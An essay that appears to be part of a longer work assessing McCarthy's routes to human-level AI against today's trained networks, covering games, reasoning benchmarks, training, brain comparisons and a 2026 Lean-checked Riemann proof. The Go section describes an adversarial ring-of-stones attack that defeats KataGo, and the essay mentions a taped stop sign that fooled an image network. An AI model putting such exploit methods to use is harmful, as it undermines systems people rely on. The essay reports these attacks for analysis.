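In NETtalk, training fixed how strongly each unit affected every other, whereas attention in a language model recalculates for each text how strongly one piece should affect another. So McCarthy was right that people needn't adjust thousands of connections to use a new fact, but wrong if he thought this counted against networks in general. Smolensky's rule interpreter would have needed its connections to change instantly, while a language model holds the new fact in its temporary activity. The surname He is no longer a special difficulty, because "Mr" or "Professor" in front of it affects how the model treats it.

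The same method can identify the butler's pantry. If a description of a house mentions each room separately, the model can compare any room with any other, and identifying the pantry requires only two comparisons, with the kitchen and the dining room. A network with a separate input for each pair of rooms would need 45 inputs for a ten-room house and ten more for an eleventh room. Attention uses the same trained strengths for every pair, so a bigger house takes more calculation, but the network doesn't have to be redesigned. McCarthy had asked what the inputs and outputs would be for a network that could identify every room in a house, and both turned out to be text.

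In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a prompt containing a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. However, Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam later found that in tests of this kind nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the grammar's explanations. McCarthy wanted a program that people could *tell* things, but these models still seemed to learn a language better from examples than from rules.

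### Go, and chess with less search

McCarthy also set tests for AI as a whole, and didn't care whether a network or a logical program passed them. On his 2007 page for lay readers, he called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought a player has to divide a Go position into parts, analyse each one, and then work out how they affect each other. In his view, nobody had programmed this properly.

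AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined trained networks with search, beat the European Go champion 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, beat the version that had played Lee 100–0.

These programs pass the test, but McCarthy's diagnosis had some merit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman successor to AlphaGo. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, while KataGo kept playing as if the group were safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. Judging the ring means following a chain of stones around the board, which resembles deciding whether a figure is connected, a problem that the perceptrons Minsky and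 Papert studied needed very large resources to solve. KataGo is a far more powerful network, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Retraining KataGo against the trick helped, but new attacks still succeeded in 2024.

Chess disappointed McCarthy for a different reason. The machine Deep Thought beat its first grandmaster in the late 1980s, and McCarthy (1989) remarked that it had used millions of times as much computation as its opponent. He took heavy computation as a sign that the programmers didn't understand how people play. In a 1997 review in *Science*, he proposed that tournaments admit only programs with severe limits on computation. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes a passage from the review about an early result by Barbara Liskov, who found that what chess books teach about winning certain endgames is something like a way of telling which of two positions is better, rather than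 a procedure.

Trained networks turned out to be very good at evaluating chess positions. In results published in 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the other 839, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million or so. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network that doesn't look ahead at all. It scores each possible move and plays the best one, and it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

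Networks thus reduced search during a game, as McCarthy wanted, but their training relied on a great deal of it. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, and the network that doesn't look ahead learned from about 15 billion judgements that Stockfish had made by searching. McCarthy also wanted researchers to learn about thinking from chess, as biologists had learned about heredity from fruit flies. There has been less progress on that, but Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted a few unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better at puzzles that used them.

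### Science from the web

McCarthy complained in 2005 that no program could learn a branch of science from textbooks on the Web. Language models trained on the Web were still more than a decade away. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant subject got 65 per cent right, while skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even with access to the Web. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 39 per cent. OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best models were scoring above 90 per cent.

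Language models answer this doubt, at least for gaining knowledge from text. McCarthy probably imagined a program that worked through a textbook as a student does, and a student needs only a few books, while a language model needs trillions of words. But his complaint was that no program could gain knowledge by reading at all, and he didn't limit how much it could read.

### Solid objects behind flat pictures

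McCarthy cared more about another kind of learning, which works out the reality behind appearances. According to *The elephant in the dark* (2006), he said in a talk at Imperial College London on 31 August 2006 that most machine learning research had been about classifying appearances, which isn't enough for a robot or a person. People worked out, for example, that matter consists of atoms long before anyone could see one or knew how big they were. In 1999 he had proposed a puzzle in which the solver sees only a flat display and has to discover the three-dimensional objects that produce it. By 2006 he had made a little progress on it with Ramon Otero and Stephen Muggleton, whose speciality was programs that learn logical rules from examples.

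Trained networks now recover depth very well from ordinary photographs. In 2025 researchers at Oxford and Meta published VGGT, a network that works out the shape of a scene and the camera positions from as few as one picture or as many as hundreds, often in under a second. That November Meta released SAM 3D, which builds a solid model of an object, including its hidden sides, from a single photograph. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that computers' ways of representing three dimensions were not as good as the ones people evidently use, but this is no longer a serious obstacle.

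But the researchers had trained these networks on scenes whose three-dimensional shape they already knew, whereas nobody tells the solver of McCarthy's puzzle what sort of thing is behind the display. A 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues comes closer to the puzzle. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where a planet would go next. When they trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best fitted those answers made no physical sense and varied from one group of solar systems to another. The network had learned to predict the planets' motion without learning the law that governs it. It was a small network trained on one narrow kind of data, so the result doesn't prove that larger ones must fail. But it does show that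 accurate prediction is poor evidence of having found what lies behind the data, so McCarthy's distinction between appearance and reality still matters.

### Crossing the river again

McCarthy used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to study elaboration tolerance. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used a version of it to test language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In this version, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more.

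Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always move a stack of five disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves. But it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11, and typically made a mistake after about four moves. The team suspected that the model's training data contained few examples of the larger river puzzles. But the three-pair version is an old puzzle, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. If the model had seen it in that form, it could not apply the solution to actors and agents, which is the sort of change McCarthy thought a program should handle easily.

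Critics soon found that some of the test puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across, and the Apple team had tested six and more. When the critics kept to solvable cases, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Cases of that size are easier than they sound, because they need a boat for at least four, which can take two complete pairs over and bring one pair back until everyone is across. A hundred pairs take 197 crossings this way, but nobody is ever separated from their agent. Three pairs with a boat for two takes fewer crossings but is harder, because some crossings have to split the pairs up. The mistake in the tests doesn't explain why models failed that case.

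Shojaee and colleagues also ran a test McCarthy would have liked, putting a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Length was part of the problem for the largest towers, since 15 disks take 32,767 moves and the models had room for only about 64,000 pieces of text. In a reply that June, Alex Lawsen reported that models could easily write a short program that prints all the moves. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. People had designed that division of the work, so the result is a success for the whole system more than for the model.

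Other tests made small changes to familiar problems. In 2024 people told chatbots that a man with a goat wanted to cross a river, and some chatbots replied with the several crossings he would need if he also had a wolf and a cabbage. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues tested this more carefully in 2025 by editing 279 hard mathematics problems just enough that the usual method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for a Google reasoning model. Some of the mistakes came from applying the old method anyway. Still, the models solved most of the altered problems, which no logical program could have read. The results show that McCarthy's worry applied to networks as late as 2025, but they may not hold for the models of December 2026, because developers have replaced the tested models several times since.

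### Facts that have to last

A fact in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. Making it permanent without keeping the text means training it into the connection strengths, and McCarthy's objection to NETtalk applies more strongly to facts stored that way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, but often failed to identify him when given her name. A database of logical sentences could answer both questions from one entry. A language model can do the same when the fact is in its prompt, because attention can relate the two names in either direction.

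Developers therefore often save what a user has told a model as written notes and add them to the prompt next time. McCarthy might have recognized this solution, since it keeps the lasting facts in sentences that a person can read and correct, as he wanted. However, the sentences are in English, and a trained network draws the conclusions.

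## Do today's trained networks belong to either route?

An untrained language model writes gibberish because its connection strengths start as random numbers. Nobody then types in the rules of English grammar or the fact that penguins don't fly. Whether such a network belongs to one of McCarthy's routes depends partly on how those numbers become useful and what its builders have to understand to make that happen.

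### Predict, measure, adjust

Developers first collect trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code, and cut them into pieces. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the piece that actually comes next in the text. If the network gave that piece a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The training program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each connection's strength would have reduced the error, and moves the strength a little in that direction.

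Suppose the text is "Penguins can't fly", the network has read the first two words, and its whole vocabulary is "fly" and "swim". The score for "swim" is fixed at 0. The score for "fly" comes through one connection, from a unit whose output is 2. The strength of that connection, w, is −0.5, so the score is 2 × −0.5 = −1. One adjustment goes like this:

1. Predict. The network turns scores into probabilities in the same way that attention turns them into shares. Since e⁻¹ is about 0.37 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of "fly" is 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or about 0.27.
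2. Measure. The error is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31.
3. Find the slope. Raising w slightly would lower the error at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.27) = 1.46 for each unit of w.
4. Adjust. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to w, which becomes −0.5 + 0.146 = −0.354.

The score for "fly" is now about −0.71, its probability is 0.33 and the error is 1.11. The network still gives "swim" a higher probability, but by a smaller margin. In a real model, the program adjusts billions of connections at once, averaging over many pieces of text before each step. Most of those connections are many layers away from the output, so the program finds their slopes by working backwards from the error, a method called backpropagation.

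A model that has only had this training tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on tasks, using reinforcement learning. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest version, a success changes w exactly as above and a failure changes it in the opposite direction. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that language models and game-playing programs rely on much the same error-driven learning and differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback.

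This later training is one reason "just autocomplete" describes the finished product poorly. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) thinks the phrase describes something real about the systems, but not the whole. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the effort now goes into training on tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start his own company, said that AI companies were already using more computation for reinforcement learning than for predicting text, but he was relying on what people said on Twitter (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

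People still decide how many layers the network has, how attention works, how to measure the error, which texts to train it on, which tasks to set and how to check the answers. Training sets the connection strengths, so people control what the network learns about penguins only through their choice of texts.

### Ideas borrowed from the brain

McCarthy's 2004 slides classed neural nets under the biological approach. Neural nets do draw on biology for more than the model neuron. *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, a 2018 essay from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), lists more than a dozen ideas that AI took from neuroscience and psychology.

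The visual cortex inspired convolution, which was for years the standard method for recognizing images. Neighbouring cells in the cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Some respond to an edge in one exact place, while others respond to it anywhere within a small area. A convolutional network applies the same small set of connection strengths at every position in a picture, so if it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect one anywhere.

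In research on reward learning, psychology influenced AI, and AI later helped to explain the brain. Experiments on how animals learn to expect food inspired an algorithm called temporal difference learning, which adjusts its predictions by the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it now expects. If it predicted 8 points and now expects 10, the error is +2. Neuroscientists later used the algorithm to interpret the activity of neurons that release dopamine, which seem to signal this kind of error.

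Borrowing these ideas does not amount to imitating a brain, and they matter less to language models than to the image and game programs of the 2010s. A Stanford HAI essay traces the attention mechanism to the human attentional system, but the calculation is a weighted average that nobody took from measurements of neurons. The essay also points out two large differences between networks and brains. Backpropagation changes connections throughout the network using the error at its output, whereas a synapse can change only in response to what physically reaches it. A connection in a network is also a single number, while a synapse involved in memory can contain hundreds of kinds of molecules.

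A better argument for putting language models on the biological route is that they imitate people, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, criticizes them for. But they imitate what people write, not human physiology or a theory of human psychology. If a web page contains the line "47 + 38 = 85", a model can learn to produce it whether the writer carried the one, rounded up, or used a calculator. The text usually doesn't reveal which method the writer used. Newell and Simon wanted to know that about a person, but a developer doesn't need to know it to train a language model.

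### Do networks end up working like brains?

Training might still make a network work like a brain, even though nobody designed it to. Neuroscientists test this by playing people a story while recording their brain activity, and giving a language model the same words. For each word, they take the numbers in one of the model's layers and fit a simple formula that predicts the brain signal from them. Then they test the formula on parts of the story they held back.

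Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, did this with electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They compared the recordings with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers. In Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe important for language, the early layers best predicted activity near the start of a word, and the deeper layers best predicted activity that came later. For words that the model had guessed correctly, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best prediction was 0.85. The model also predicted brain activity better than a description built from linguists' categories, such as speech sounds and grammar. They took this as evidence that models and brains share principles of computation. (They published a correction to the paper in April 2026.)

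Other researchers doubt how much a good prediction proves. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reexamined an influential 2021 study in which GPT-2 XL had seemed to account for all the predictable brain activity in one set of recordings. That study had fitted its formula on some sentences from a passage and tested it on others from the same passage. Brain signals drift slowly, so the signals during neighboring sentences are similar, whatever the sentences mean. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that encoded only which sentences were close together in time, with no information about language, and it did as well as GPT-2 XL. When they held back whole passages for testing instead, the dummy's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. They note that many other studies avoid this mistake.

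*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. In all three languages, models predicted activity across much of the brain. But the choice of layer made little difference, and lists of numbers that represent a word in its context did not consistently predict activity better than lists that stay the same in every context. So some of the similarity is real and seems to come from stable information about what words mean, but models and brains may not go through the same steps. The study doesn't refute Goldstein's result, because the scanner took one image every two seconds and the sequence in Broca's area lasts only a fraction of that time.

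Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) set a much stricter standard. A model had to beat several controls, such as its own numbers shifted to the wrong moments in the story, and pass three further kinds of test. None of the 146 comparisons passed. However, in one set of podcast recordings, even one listener's brain activity did not match another's well enough to pass the relevant test, so the models' failure there means little.

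There is a similar dispute about reasoning. One group reported that the longer people take on a problem, a measure of its difficulty, the more text a reasoning model writes before answering. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, reply that this correlation doesn't show that people and models reason alike. This seems right, since a long sum takes more steps than a short one for a person, an abacus or a calculator.

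*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT-2 XL poorly predicted some of people's brain responses to stories, mainly those involving social and emotional matters and physical common sense. Further training on these subjects improved the match. But GPT-2 XL, like most of the models in such comparisons, is small and old, so the models of December 2026 may not have the same gaps.

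Even a close match with the brain wouldn't put language models on McCarthy's biological route, which was to build machines by studying people first. Nobody built these models that way. Brains and language models could be similar because both have to deal with human language, just as dolphins and sharks have similar shapes because both have to swim fast.

### Are they programs in McCarthy's sense?

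If language models don't come from the study of people, perhaps they belong to the programming route by default. Their developers need no brain data and keep a design if it lowers the error or solves more tasks. In 2007, McCarthy wrote that AI researchers are free to use methods not observed in people, or methods that need far more computing than people can do. He had also classed genetic algorithms as engineering. If breeding programs at random counts as engineering, adjusting connection strengths seems to count too.

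Some of the design also rests on facts about the world. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, so people design the front end of a convolutional network to allow for that instead of using far more computation to make the network learn it. An engineer who had never heard of the visual cortex could have reached the same design by thinking about photographs. Convolution, the favourite example of borrowing from the brain, is therefore also a fair example of McCarthy's method of studying the problem and building in what you find.

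But most of a language model's abilities did not come about that way. On the same 2007 page, McCarthy wrote that programs' abilities correspond to the mechanisms "that program designers understand well enough to put in programs". This describes STRIPS and MYCIN well, but it is false of a language model, which can explain a joke although none of its developers could have written down how to explain jokes. McCarthy described his route as studying common sense facts and *formalizing* them, and the developers of language models have skipped the formalizing. He also faulted chess programs for their heavy computation, which he took as a sign of ignorance. By that standard, the vast computation used to train a language model is a sign of ignorance too.

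### Success without the understanding

McCarthy wrote in 2004 that if logic led to human-level AI, people would have learned how to represent the information available for achieving goals. He added that "a learning or evolutionary system might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding." He meant this as an argument for logic, which aimed at understanding as well as performance. But it also describes a way to human-level AI that requires neither knowledge of how people think nor an adequate theory of the problems they solve. Among the early proposals, Turing's child machine came closest to this.

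Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that this is the way that works. His reason is economic. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a research project, a method that can use more of it will overtake one that depends on what researchers know. The two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount are search and learning. Building in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off. He gave four examples:

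- In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and trained networks later went further in the same direction.
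- In vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

Sutton's lesson counts against both of McCarthy's routes. He warns against "building in how we think we think", which is what Newell and Simon did. He also tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because the world's complexity is endless and a program should discover it for itself. Apart from symmetries, these are roughly what McCarthy wanted to formalize.

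Brooks replied within a week that people's ingenuity was still needed but had moved to designing the network, devising the training and assembling the data. He called it sleight of hand to leave this work out of the account. He mentioned an image network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and he thought building in a way of judging colour would be no more artificial than collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach it. He also objected that a network needs millions of examples where a child may need only a handful.

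Brooks is right about where the work went, but it is a different kind of work. McCarthy had to think about boats, oars and bridges to make a program that could cope with the missionaries and cannibals problem. The transformer's designers didn't have to think about any of these, and the same design works for law, cookery and chemistry. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson but distinguishes knowing about a subject from specializing in it. It argues that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but a system that works only on proteins will still have an advantage.

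Sutton's advice against building in symmetries looks too strong. If you rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and a designer can build this into a network rather than have the network learn it. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh that compared the two kinds of network and found that those with the built-in symmetry remained better as the networks grew. But this is one narrow problem, and physicists know its symmetry exactly. Nobody has such exact knowledge of everyday life, which may be why building in knowledge has worked so much better for molecules than for common sense.

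Language models are also not a clear example of the bitter lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the matter in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it an interesting question. The models use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also quoted McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which depends on having goals, and said that predicting the next word is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Patel answered that models trained to solve mathematics problems do have a goal, and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, since a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning how the world behaves.

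Patel's argument is stronger for current models. A model that has practised on tasks with checked results has learned from the consequences of its own attempts, even if it started from human text. But Sutton's point about text matters for classifying the models. Cyc's staff wrote down what people know in logic, sentence by sentence, whereas language models learn from billions of sentences that people had already written for each other. Both approaches use human knowledge, but the developers of language models don't supply an account of how that knowledge fits together or how to use it.

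For that reason it seems best to treat trained networks as a separate route. The model neuron and some other ideas came from the study of brains, and the practice of judging designs by results came from engineering. These borrowings aren't enough to make trained networks an example of either route McCarthy described, because both of his routes depended on researchers understanding what they were building, and training mostly does without that understanding.

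### A trained model with a logical checker

Trained networks draw on McCarthy's kind of work when developers connect them to a program that checks their answers by rule. In the simplest arrangement, a model writes a computer program and another program runs it on test cases. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test.

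Lean is a language in which people and models write proofs that a computer can check. Take the statement that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. A proof in Lean is

fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

Here h is the assumption that p and q are both true, h.1 is its first half and h.2 its second. The checker confirms that h.2 proves q, that h.1 proves p, and that the statement requires them in that order. If a model writes ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the checker rejects it, because h.1 proves p where a proof of q is required. The result doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the proof or how many bad ones it wrote first. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

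The problem in Yates's title is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matches the expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

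Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed the expertise of Alpöge, who was guiding Claude. He wrote, though, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Experts could not follow the outline he posted. One told the magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

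Pairing a trained model with a proof checker uses several of McCarthy's ideas. A proof checker is the sort of mechanical test by which he defined a problem in the early 1950s, and in 1962 he published a paper on using computers to check mathematical proofs. The trained model replaces the hopeless method of trying every possibility in turn. The proof consists of explicit sentences in a formal language, so anyone can check that the conclusion follows.

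The rest of his programme is missing. In 2004 McCarthy wrote that mathematical logic covers "all guaranteed correct reasoning" but not all good reasoning, and that common sense also needs nonmonotonic methods. Lean handles the guaranteed kind. Its definitions settle in advance everything that can matter to a proof, so it works in what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation and couldn't settle an everyday question such as whether a traveller should take a taxi. It also doesn't need the heuristics he hoped people would write down as sentences, because training gives the model a sense of which step to try next.

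McCarthy expected logic to bring understanding, but it hasn't yet in the case Torres (2026) describes. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it. There is no paper for people to read, because the written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

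## Is either route ahead?

The claim that one of McCarthy's routes is ahead could mean that it is on course to reach human-level AI first, that it can get there without discoveries from the other route, or that its lead is too large for the other ever to close. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a route might come first only by relying heavily on the other's discoveries, or it might trail far behind for fifty years and still reach human-level AI.

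Each test depends partly on what machines can do now, and as of December 2026 trained networks can do far more than anything else people have built.

### What the best models can do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, scores 41.3 per cent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent. Professionals still did better work on most of the projects, down from nearly all of them a year earlier.

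FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the evaluation group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports a score of 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Models have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the main ones. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster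 of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes the same day.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. It puts a player into an unfamiliar environment with no instructions in words, and the player has to discover the goal and how things work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, since they can remember their reasoning between moves. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

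Nobody has built a logical program or a model of a brain that could even attempt most of these tests.

### Is this human-level AI?

AI companies usually call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) explains that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the name for a book in the early 2000s. By then "artificial intelligence" covered everything from chess programs to spam filters, and he and his colleagues wanted a name for the field's original ambition. They later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997. AGI is roughly what McCarthy meant by human-level AI, but people use the term for quite different things.

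Some think human-level AI has arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it has in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, provided that they are compared fairly and without a bias towards humans. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

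Others disagree. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the public evidence couldn't settle the matter because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge by.

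Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, evidently thinks AGI isn't here yet, since he expects it within two or three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His standard is the "Einstein test", which he proposed in February 2026 and which 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Researchers would give an AI all scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Almost no human could do this. It may be a good test of originality, but it is much harder than what McCarthy asked for.

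The proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't settle the dispute either. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AGI can't have arrived, because then Claude wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. He is right that Claude needed help, but no mathematician had proved the hypothesis alone in more than 160 years, so needing help with it isn't much evidence of being below human level.

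The answer depends largely on the definition:

| What counts as human level | Relevant evidence | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | No |
| Learning new skills as efficiently as people (the emphasis of François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests) | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes in these environments, but they are only one kind of task |
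| Original discovery of Einstein's kind (Hassabis) | New proofs, mostly of statements that people had already proposed | No, by his own account |
| Solving problems and achieving goals in the world as well as people do (McCarthy) | All of the above | In some abilities |

Nils Nilsson, who helped build STRIPS, proposed in 2005 that researchers measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index is the current test closest to this, though it covers only work that a freelancer can deliver online.

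The last row of the table needs some explanation. McCarthy expected programs to have some human abilities long before others, and current models are uneven in just that way. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a success rate of 50 per cent is acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, the second figure would be much higher:

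12 hours × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 3.9 hours

The shortfall suggests that Astra fails at some fairly short tasks and completes some very long ones, so its success depends on what a task involves as well as how long the task takes.

The same article describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without evaluating them, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Running a shop is a good example of the common sense informatic situation, while a proof in Lean is the opposite. But many new shops run by people also lose money, and one shop is a very small sample.

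McCarthy's definition concerns only what a machine can achieve. A critic could object to judging machines by results at all, because engineers built language models to predict text, whereas people got the idea of intelligence from watching one another. Comparing models and people only by results may therefore hide an important difference. That difference may well matter to whether a model understands anything, though not to whether it meets McCarthy's definition.

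People can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about where the line for AGI is. So the disagreement doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. 虎嗅网 claims it does, on the grounds that nobody would still be arguing if a machine had crossed the line. McCarthy thought there was no single line. By his definition, trained networks have passed most people in mathematics and programming but aren't yet reliable enough, across everything that people do, to count as human-level AI without qualification.

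### Who comes first?

On the first test, trained networks are so far ahead that anything else is very unlikely to reach human level before them. It hardly matters here whether they reached it in September, will reach it in 2028, or need another decade. But which of McCarthy's routes wins depends on how we classify trained networks.

If language models belong to the biological route, because they use model neurons and imitate human writing, then that route is far ahead. McCarthy's 2004 slide would support this conclusion, although he wrote on it that engineering was ahead. Max Schons comes close to classifying them this way when he tells the Allen Institute that they are "in a sense" brain simulators because they reproduce some human behaviour. He adds that they don't process information with the brain's architecture.

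Engineers designed trained networks to solve problems and kept whatever worked. If that makes the networks programs, the programming route is ahead by the same very large margin.

If they are a separate route, as seems best, the two original routes have to be compared without them. The programming route has produced theorem provers, planners and chess machines, and people use the first two every day. The biological route has produced a simulated fly that finds the source of a smell, as well as Newell and Simon's programs, which used much the same techniques as the programming route. Hand-written programs have been much more useful so far. But neither a chip verifier nor a simulated fly is anywhere near human-level AI, and the fly's nervous system at least belongs to a series known to continue up to humans. Neither route has been shown to be ahead.

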